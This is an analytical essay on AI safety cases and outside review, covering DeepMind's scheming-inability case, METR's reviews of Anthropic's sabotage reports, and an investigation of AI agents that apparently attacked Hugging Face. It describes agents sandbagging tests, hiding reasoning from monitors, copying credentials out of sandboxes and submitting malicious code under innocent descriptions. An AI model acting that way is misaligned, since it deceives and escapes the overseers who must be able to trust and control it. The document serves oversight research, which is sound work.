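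The logic of the two parts is sound. If harm requires two abilities and a model lacks either one, it can't cause the harm. The reviewers still recommend that DeepMind argue that the model lacks *both*, partly because a model with stealth alone might do harm if somebody puts the information it needs into its prompt.

How much this matters depends on whether the two inability claims would fail together. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure of each. DeepMind's version fails only if both are false, while the reviewers' version fails if either is false. If the claims are independent, the chance of failure is 4 percent for DeepMind's version and 36 percent for the reviewers'. If a single cause such as sandbagging would make both claims false at once, the chance is 20 percent for both versions. The reviewers are therefore asking for more evidence, and whether DeepMind needs it depends on whether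 the first part of its argument is true.

### How the reviewers worked

The team's six members had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and evaluation, and some had never worked on a safety case. The review took them about four person-months. Each member first read the paper alone and noted doubts, so that the group wouldn't settle on the same few. They then divided up the work of checking the logic, modelling the system, weighing the evidence and imagining ways the model could do harm.

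The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, unlike METR, which had more contact with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. It does not seem to have replied publicly since. The reviewers say closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information before spending more time on it.

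The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them find important problems, but their appendix suggests that it contributed less than this implies. Members had already listed many of the problems after the first reading. The team had just studied the method, which may have helped them find these problems, but no second team reviewed the same paper without it. The two members who weighed the evidence formally valued the exercise for making them look at the evidence from different angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

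The reviewers followed the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's approach and tried to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy. This is a good way to counter an author's optimism, but it biases the reviewers towards finding fault, so their objections need testing too.

DeepMind had itself named 10 of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list, including that a model might act too fast for its overseers and that it might have underperformed on the tests. Assurance 2.0 requires more than listing such doubts. The reviewers object that DeepMind said the case would hold in the near future but neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

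### What harm, and from which system?

DeepMind's top-level claim is that even a misaligned "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm. The paper doesn't define severe harm, though DeepMind had elsewhere described it as an incident that significantly harms humanity and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

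The reviewers also couldn't tell what "model X" included. DeepMind mostly tested the language model by itself, while employees would use it with tools, stored memory, permissions and human supervisors. The reviewers mapped out such a system as eleven components and concluded that DeepMind's tests examined only one of them. The other components could make up for abilities the language model lacks. For example, stored notes from earlier sessions could supply situational awareness, and a series of harmless-looking actions could add up to something that no monitor flags.

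"Deployment Y" was just as vague. The paper says the case covers internal deployment, which might mean within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The reviewers wanted to know who would use the model, for what, and who could stop it. They also noted that DeepMind expected the case to cover immediate successors for four months, while its engineers were working to improve planning and other skills that could make a model better at scheming.

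Because the claim was broad, the reviewers looked for routes to severe harm that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one scenario, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that has a privileged account and an open internet connection, and the agent copies credentials to an outside machine. The reviewers considered this moderately plausible. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which came to light that July, suggest the reviewers were right to worry about poorly isolated tests.

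### Does an accident refute a premise about sabotage?

The reviewers' best-known counter-examples concern DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. Nobody at either company was hiding anything, and the reviewers conclude that access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause severe harm.

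Knight Capital is a poor example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike meets the threshold, and it refutes the premise as worded in DeepMind's diagram, because that wording doesn't include intent.

DeepMind's text, however, is about deliberate sabotage, and an accident is only indirect evidence about that. Companies change their software so often that a few disastrous changes will get past review by chance. A saboteur has to find a disastrous change and get that particular one approved, but can choose one that reviewers are likely to miss and pass it off as a mistake if somebody notices. The CrowdStrike accident therefore suggests that a saboteur might need less than top human-level stealth, but it doesn't show how much less.

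A third case, which the reviewers mention only briefly, fits the premise better. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after its trader Jérôme Kerviel built up huge unauthorised positions. He deliberately deceived his overseers, and the loss was well above the threshold. But he had to invent trades to hide the positions, and he knew the bank's controls from an earlier job there. DeepMind could reply that this took exceptional stealth. The reviewers say it didn't, and neither side has defined the level of stealth precisely enough to settle the matter.

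The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a more relevant example than a faulty update, because they were AI systems acting on purpose. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents using a message board weeks before the attack, so the agents hardly had top human-level stealth. But the episode doesn't refute DeepMind's premise either, because breaking into one company falls far short of severe harm as the reviewers define it.

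DeepMind also gave little evidence for the premise. It promised "threat modelling and examples" in its diagram, but the reviewers found only a short passage asserting that oversight of employees had historically been sufficient. Very few employees ever try to destroy their employer, so a company with poor oversight could go for decades without serious sabotage. Such a history shows little about what would happen if thousands of copies of a misaligned model tried to destroy the company.

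### What the test results support

The table gives the reviewers' judgement of six premises.

| Premise | What DeepMind offered | The reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness | Two works, as expert consensus | They show that awareness matters, but set no minimum |
| People under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm | A short historical assertion | An intuitive analogy |
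| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Five tasks | Moderate support |
| Gemini does worse than people on the stealth tasks | Test scores and a few human results | Moderate support |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic awareness | Eleven tasks | Weak support |
| Gemini fails the awareness tasks | Test scores | Moderate support |

For the conclusions that matter in deployment, that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth and lacks sufficient situational awareness, the reviewers found only weak support.

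The reviewers reached these judgements by examining what each test measured. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail all of them because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation well.

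The reviewers considered two of the stealth tests informative: covering tracks and evading a monitor. The test of steering people's decisions gave weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. Current models swayed people undetected 35 to 56 percent of the time, although the reviewers thought this measured persuasion more than stealth.

The reviewers commend DeepMind for open-sourcing its evaluations, which lets anyone with access to the model rerun them. If a hundred teams did so and got the same scores, readers could be more confident in the two rows about how Gemini performed, but not in the other four. The reviewers did not rerun the evaluations themselves, but the open-source release let them study the tasks and notice that nine were nearly the same.

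### Three counter-cases

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to build a counter-case, which they originally described as an argument that the top-level claim is false. For DeepMind's paper, that would have meant arguing that Gemini could cause severe harm. The reviewers instead argued that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, which was easier and more useful. This kind of counter-case needs only one strong objection, because DeepMind's conclusion is justified only if every necessary step of its argument holds.

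In the first counter-case, the reviewers criticize DeepMind's use of evaluations. They object that the tests were narrow and that DeepMind gave no argument for ruling out sandbagging. A model with some situational awareness might see a reason to fail a test of situational awareness, so the test is least reliable when the danger is greatest. The reviewers ask for proof that Gemini was not sandbagging, which no developer could currently supply. This is a harsh criticism of DeepMind, but the lack of proof is still a good reason not to base a high-stakes decision on the scores.

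The same counter-case includes the objection that testing alone can never be enough for a system that could cause severe harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give a rule of thumb in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that explains why. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is about 50 percent. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would therefore take about 115,000 years of testing. By the same rule, E1 gives only an even chance that M would also fail all of its next 60 runs.

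Regulators certify aircraft to that standard because they know a great deal about how engineers designed and built them. The reviewers point out that DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that these tests alone were sufficient.

The second counter-case challenges human oversight. The paper doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or what they can shut down. AI agents work faster than people and produce more than anyone can read, and thousands of copies can make the same mistake at once. Overseers get tired of alerts and come to trust a system that usually works. If the model helps write the monitoring software, it can weaken oversight of itself or its successor.

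The third counter-case concerns the difference between product and process evidence. Product evidence is about the system itself, such as a test score. Process evidence is about how people built, tested and managed it. Aviation and nuclear regulators require both, and the reviewers argue that DeepMind offered only the first. They name four gaps, any one of which could undermine the case:

- **Configuration management.** Without control over changes, the results for one version may not apply to the next. CrowdStrike is a much better example here than in the argument about sabotage, because its failure was a change that nobody had checked well enough.
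- **The integrity of the tests.** An internally deployed model might be able to tamper with the software that evaluates it.
- **Governance.** Somebody must have the authority to stop a deployment when there is commercial pressure to continue.
- **Safety culture and competence.** The people who run the tests need suitable training, and must be able to report mistakes without fear of blame.

Version records like those for M would address most of the first objection, and logs that the model can't alter would help with the second. Governance and culture are harder to document, since a company can write a good policy and not follow it.

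Process evidence is also weaker for AI than for aircraft. Passengers can trust the process for certifying aircraft software partly because aircraft built under it have flown safely for decades, and no process for building frontier models has a comparable record. If DeepMind had documented perfect change control and a well-trained staff, readers would have had better reason to trust its scores but still wouldn't have known whether a model that fails those eleven tests lacks situational awareness.

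### Was the paper meant to support a deployment decision?

The reviewers held DeepMind's paper to the standard for safety cases used in deployment decisions, though they concede that they don't know whether anyone used it that way. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the paper, and the paper says that its conclusion should hold into the near future, both of which suggest a practical purpose. However, DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 calls its approach to misalignment exploratory, and the paper's top-level claim has placeholders for the model and the deployment, as a template would.

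If the paper was research, several objections are much weaker. The reviewers fault it for lacking a hazard log, numerical risk targets and a formal classification of how critical the system is, which few research papers would contain. They also list many departures from the rules of the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation. This is a little unfair, because Rushby, on his web page about assurance cases, describes the paper as organised like a safety case but not following any specific method.

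The objections to the premises do not depend on the paper's purpose, because even a research paper should have evidence for the claim that a model would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. The reviewers call the paper unusually explicit about its argument compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models, and say its shortcomings reflect the state of the field. They recommend that developers state which decision a safety case is meant to support. If DeepMind had done so, the reviewers would have known which standard to apply before they began their review, which took four person-months.

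## What can reviewers check when the evidence is confidential?

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's scheming case had little besides a published paper to work from. They might have learned from DeepMind's private files who would use the model, with what permissions, and who could stop it. Companies have fair reasons to withhold such files, since training details help competitors and an exact description of a monitor helps anyone who wants to evade it. An outsider can read the files under a confidentiality agreement, but the public then has to rely on that person's account.

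How far to rely on a review of confidential evidence depends on what the reviewer saw, who chose the material, and whether a harsh verdict could have been made public. METR has published enough about its work inside Anthropic and OpenAI to answer these questions at least partly.

### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind a ruling that Opus 4 fell below one of the company's capability thresholds.

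METR agreed that the risk was low. It also found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one. Only two redactions mattered to its assessment, one about the growth in computing used to train Opus 4 and one about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

The main dispute was over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that keeping quiet about a bad goal may not be a complex task. Training could make it a habit that requires no written reasoning for a monitor to catch. The same could be true of recognising a test. METR considered these objections significant but not serious enough to change the conclusion. Its objections fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft of its review to 3 and 9 in the final version, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

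METR expected its assessment to depend on certain assumptions about the model, so it sent Anthropic a checklist asking it to confirm or deny each one. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts. Anthropic completed the checklist, but its answers are not public.

METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, but had interviewed only one by publication. That person's beliefs broadly matched the checklist, which is weak evidence that the answers were right. If one employee in ten knew that an answer was false, METR would need 22 random interviews to have a 90 percent chance of reaching one of them.

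Follow-up questions exposed a doubtful claim that a signed statement alone would have left unchanged. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could be doubtful without anyone having been dishonest.

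### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, read another internal critique, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepts that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though METR would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, so a reader might have reached much the same conclusions from public evidence.

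METR had two main objections. The first was that the model might have recognised the alignment tests, and that those tests had missed some misbehaviour found elsewhere, though none of it was severe. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One of Anthropic's four central claims was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests. METR recorded its own position on that claim as "uncertain".

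Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of the significant ones was that Anthropic had looked for the source of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, although earlier stages of training could produce them too. The other was that Anthropic hadn't specified, in testable terms, which abilities sabotage would require. METR kept its two main objections and its overall verdict.

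METR recommends reading its February review because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is good advice, since a first submission is better evidence of how well a company reasons without outside correction, which is the usual situation.

Readers also need to know whether the public report is the one METR reviewed. When METR published its reviews, it expected the public report to match the March version in content but not necessarily in wording, and promised a new review if any difference affected its opinions. A hash of the redacted draft would let readers check for themselves whether the text had changed.

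METR withdrew or softened several objections because of information Anthropic had shared privately. Readers can see the objections but not the information that answered them. In one private disclosure, Anthropic said that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task, had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

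### A missing survey answer

METR's third review, from spring 2026, covered the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which addresses the danger that a model could carry out research and development without people. Anthropic again relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff, in which it asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software and tools. Anthropic reported that none thought so.

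Five of the sixteen survey respondents had at first answered differently, with three thinking it likely and two thinking it already possible. METR had written in its sabotage reviews that all five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. For the new review, Anthropic shared more about those conversations, which showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's (2026) executive summary describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one. Confidential access was useful here because METR had criticised the same survey twice without being able to see the error.

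Even when counted correctly, the survey responses were weak evidence. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer on offer was "<50% chance". If fifteen people had each believed there was a 40 percent chance, the result would have looked just as reassuring. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to rule a danger threshold in or out, which may have influenced their answers. METR also noted that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully replacing researchers.

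METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It sent Anthropic two versions of this review on 27 April. The second leaves out the miscount and one minor objection because METR expected Anthropic to fix both problems.

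Across the three reviews, METR had to take several things wholly or partly on good faith.

| Subject | What METR had to go on |
|---|---|
| Growth in effective computing between models (2025) | Anthropic's estimates and some of its method, which METR could not directly verify |
| Whether staff had reported breaches of safety policy related to sabotage (2025) | Anthropic's statement that it had received no such reports |
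| The 4 percent of training environments that an automated scan failed to cover (February 2026) | Anthropic's account of a basic human check, which found them no more worrying than the rest |
| What Anthropic said to the five employees about their survey answers (spring 2026) | Summaries of the conversations |

### What a veto does to a favourable review

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from both 2026 reviews and could veto their publication. It requested one rewording in the sabotage review and none in the other. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

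A company's veto over publication does less damage to a review's value if the public knows that the review is happening. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a company's case is sound. The reviewer would endorse a sound case 90 percent of the time and an unsound one 30 percent of the time, and the company vetoes every unfavourable review. If a favourable review appears, the reader's estimate should rise to about 92 percent, the same as without the veto. If no review appears, only a reader who knew to expect one should lower the estimate, to about 36 percent.

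Throughout the process, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders could have noticed if Anthropic had vetoed publication of the review. This does not protect against subtler pressure, which could lead a reviewer to soften its wording to keep the company's goodwill.

Anthropic also does not get an outside review of every risk report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the August 2026 report, but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

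### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders deeper access than any of these reviews, but for a much shorter time. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

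OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's plans for fixing the problems. METR did not see OpenAI's report on the attack before publication and did not check its claims.

The choice of records mattered as much as the choice of dates. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample can't show what share of agents joined the attack, because agents that stayed out were less likely to be included. After METR complained of gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95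 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR describes these agents as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol did not clearly state that this was deceptive.

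About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were also running Sol, and METR could not rule out that the AI analysts it used had misled it. In February, METR had advised Anthropic to use several different models for important reviews, partly to reduce the risk of collusion. Using another company's model to read OpenAI's transcripts would have followed that advice, but OpenAI would have had to let the transcripts leave its systems or bring in a competitor's model. METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

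OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed the report to quote 30 passages from the agents' reasoning, and METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR opened the report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a similar statement covering all four companies. Such a statement is very useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

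OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Sixty-one pages for the company

METR and Redwood Research ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to a Reuters report carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on its devices, which stayed in the building.

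The public received only a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers cannot judge how much is missing. CNA reports that both organisations expect more openness next time.

OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes. The fixes would be among the easier things for an outsider to check. The reviewers could rerun the tests that exposed each problem and publish only whether the tests still expose it, which would reveal little about how the safeguards work.

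### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it calls embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer under agreed terms of access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can receive models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and internal documents, depending on what each evaluation needs. The table gives the scope as Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

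| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests for post-training, the stages after a model's initial training | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only internally |
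| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo's redaction rules are the most detailed. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

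A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. If an employee told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could publicly report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

Transluce's agreement is the most directly connected to safety cases, because OpenAI is to give it safety case documentation along with the tests and their results. Transluce can therefore compare what a test measures with the claim it is used to support. For the invented company, a reviewer would compare C0 with the simulated network and ask whether the network resembles the real ones (A2).

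But its task is to assess the tests, not the whole safety case. A second study of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, is meant to cover how the results influence release decisions. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also a serious limitation, because it would cover a model like M, which only the company's engineers use.

### Is this employee-level access?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall well short of that promise. The engagements are brief, the assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

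Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls METR's part extremely narrow, although he thinks the four projects are reasonable in themselves. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that these terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. All three have a dispute with OpenAI, but they worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and know how such access operates in practice.

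In its announcement, OpenAI defends the terms as a balance between deep access and security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It says it developed the rules with input from the assessors, and that nobody has yet standardised such arrangements. It calls this a first phase, with more embedded engagements to come in the longer term, and says the work supports its commitments under September's White House accord, in which it agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't explain what became of Altman's promise.

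The missing access could matter a great deal. In July, OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of message boards that some of their staff knew about. An assessor with one training run's transcripts and a short list of approved interviewees might never notice such a gap between what staff knew and what leaders understood, but would have a better chance with access to internal messages.

Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness, a possible conflict of interest. Its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is to have access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Good access is less useful if the evaluator might lose a large client by reporting what it finds. A group of evaluators has argued in an open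 letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

### Matching the claim to the disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues want the NeurIPS conference to require reproducible safety claims. In May 2026, they proposed three levels of disclosure: public, available to approved researchers under controlled conditions, and restricted for the most sensitive material. A developer that disclosed less would have to make a weaker claim. For E1, the invented test in which M failed all 60 runs, the rule might work as follows.

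| Where the evidence is | Who can check it | What the company could claim |
|---|---|---|
| The network, prompts and transcripts are public | Anyone with access to M | M fails this test, and others can confirm it |
| Approved researchers receive them under an agreement | Those researchers | M fails this test, according to us and two approved teams |
| They stay inside the company | An embedded assessor at most | We report that M failed this test |

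The proposal's controlled and restricted levels are meant to address the objection that publishing the details of a dangerous test would help attackers and let future models train on the answers. A company can keep a working network attack private and still publish the test's scoring rule, number of runs and uncertainty, which are almost useless to an attacker.

Cost is a harder problem. Preparing a test for outsiders takes staff time, and ARC Prize's results for a single model on one set of games cost tens of thousands of dollars. These costs would burden university researchers more than a frontier developer. The proposal's rule about claims helps somewhat, because a team that can't afford full disclosure can still publish if it claims less. Releasing stored transcripts is much cheaper than paying for new runs, and lets outsiders check the grading.

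The rule has its own problems. Readers tend to drop qualifications, so "we report that M failed" can easily become "M is safe" in a headline. Also, a conference can enforce its rules only on papers submitted to it, and developers publish most of their safety claims elsewhere.

### Proving a score without revealing the model or the test

Cryptography and specially designed chips could reduce the need to trust a company's account. Suppose the company won't hand over M's weights, and a government institute won't hand over its simulated network because it fears the company will train on it. Both still want the public to know M's score.

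One solution is trusted hardware, meaning a processor with a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Some server processors and AI chips already have this feature. The test would take five steps:

1. The company publishes a hash of M's weights, and the institute publishes a hash of its test. Both inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The chip loads the program into the sealed area, hashes it, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed message is called an attestation.
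3. The company and the institute each check the attestation. They then send the weights and the test in encrypted form, which only the sealed area can decrypt.
4. The program checks both against the published hashes, runs the test and erases its copies.
5. The chip signs a short statement containing the hashes and the score.

A reader who trusts the chip knows that the model matching one hash achieved a certain score on the test matching a second hash. Neither side has seen the other's secret. M's commands must also run inside the sealed area, or the company could learn about the simulated network by watching the traffic.

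Here the company physically possesses the machine and has a motive to cheat. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, but it required physical access. A company with such a key could sign any score it liked. The test should therefore run in a building that the company doesn't control.

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. The company would prove this statement:

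There exist weights *W* and a test *T* such that hash(*W*) = *h*₁, hash(*T*) = *h*₂ and score(*W*, *T*, *r*) = 0 out of 60.

The two hashes and the random seed *r* are public, while *W* and *T* stay secret. One common method turns the whole computation into equations and encodes the values at every step as polynomials. If any step is wrong, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points, so checking one random point will almost certainly expose the error. With a degree of one billion and 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false proof would pass about 3 times in 10³⁰. Random masking prevents the checked values from revealing anything about *W* and *T*.

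In the standard version, whoever builds the proof needs both *W* and *T*, so the institute would have to show the company its test, though the public would see neither *W* nor *T*. Trusted hardware avoids this problem. More elaborate methods let the two parties build the proof together, but they require even more computation.

The main obstacle is that proving a computation takes far more work than doing it. The 60 runs in the manifest for E1 took about 18 hours, and if the proof took 1,000 times as long, it would take about two years. These proofs also usually use whole numbers, so the company would have to round M's weights and calculations, and the rounded model might behave slightly differently from the one the engineers use. Until proofs require much less computation, trusted hardware is the more practical choice for long agent tests.

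Both methods establish that a particular calculation took place, but the company could still mislead. It could run the test with many random seeds and publish only the best result. To prevent this, each side can commit to a secret number beforehand, and the seed can be computed from both numbers. The company could also prove only its reassuring scores, so it would still need to give an outsider its plan before testing. And the public can't learn anything about the model in use from *h*₁ unless somebody checks that the engineers' machines run weights with the same hash.

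Even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the test was useful, since the network might be one that nobody could break into. Secrecy makes this kind of flaw harder to find, because fewer people can read the test. The institute could let a few skilled attackers try the network in confidence, then publish their results with the network's hash. If any of them succeeded, the public would know that people could break into the network that M had failed to break into.

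## Do documented safety cases make systems safer?

The practices described so far make the evidence in a safety case easier to check. This matters much more if safety cases prevent accidents, and frontier AI is too new for us to know whether they do. Other industries have written safety cases for decades. In aviation, one aircraft caught fire in flight eighteen months after engineers and officials had finished its safety case.

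### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, traced the disaster to a pump under maintenance. The day shift had removed its safety valve and covered the opening with a metal plate. When another pump failed, the night shift started the first one without knowing that the valve was missing, and fuel leaked out and exploded.

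The platform's operator had a written procedure to prevent this. Maintenance staff had to fill in a permit for each job, and nobody was supposed to start a machine while its permit was open. Cullen found that staff often ignored the procedure. Government inspectors had visited the platform a month earlier but checked it too superficially to notice.

In his 1990 report, Cullen proposed that each operator write a safety case for each platform. The operator would have to show that it had identified and controlled the major hazards and given workers a way to shelter and escape. The government agreed, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. Cullen thought a safety case should be an aid to thinking and not an end in itself, according to Charles Haddon-Cave's speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

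### The Nimrod

Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, had investigated the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, which had been produced for its own sake. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression system.

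The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an inquiry passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The hot pipe was on their hazard list as H73. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes how all three organisations missed the danger.

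| Step | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Assessing the hazards | BAE left 40 percent of them "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". H73 was both. |
| Handing over the work | BAE gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left. |
| Checking the work | The project team didn't read BAE's reports carefully, but signed them off. |
| Giving independent advice | QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. |
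| Deciding about the remaining hazards | The project team rated H73 "Tolerable". |

All of these stemmed from an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. By the rule of thumb in the discussion of DeepMind's case, even 30 years without such a fire would give only a 50% chance of another 30 without one. There was also a specific warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod before the project team had finished the safety case.

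Better version records would not have saved XV230. Anyone who read BAE's list carefully would have seen that much of the work was unfinished, but the people responsible for checking the list did not check it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case written with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident. The accident is therefore evidence against bad safety cases, but only weak evidence against safety cases in general.

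Whether safety cases make systems safer depends partly on how common bad ones are. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) lists a dozen faults that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases generally. Officials routinely paid consultants to write them, some of whom may never have seen the type of aircraft involved. The engineers and crews who knew most about the Nimrod had no part in its safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

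Cullen had heard similar complaints when he investigated the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove, in London. One witness, a former railway inspector, told him that auditors tended to follow the paperwork instead of checking what people actually did, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

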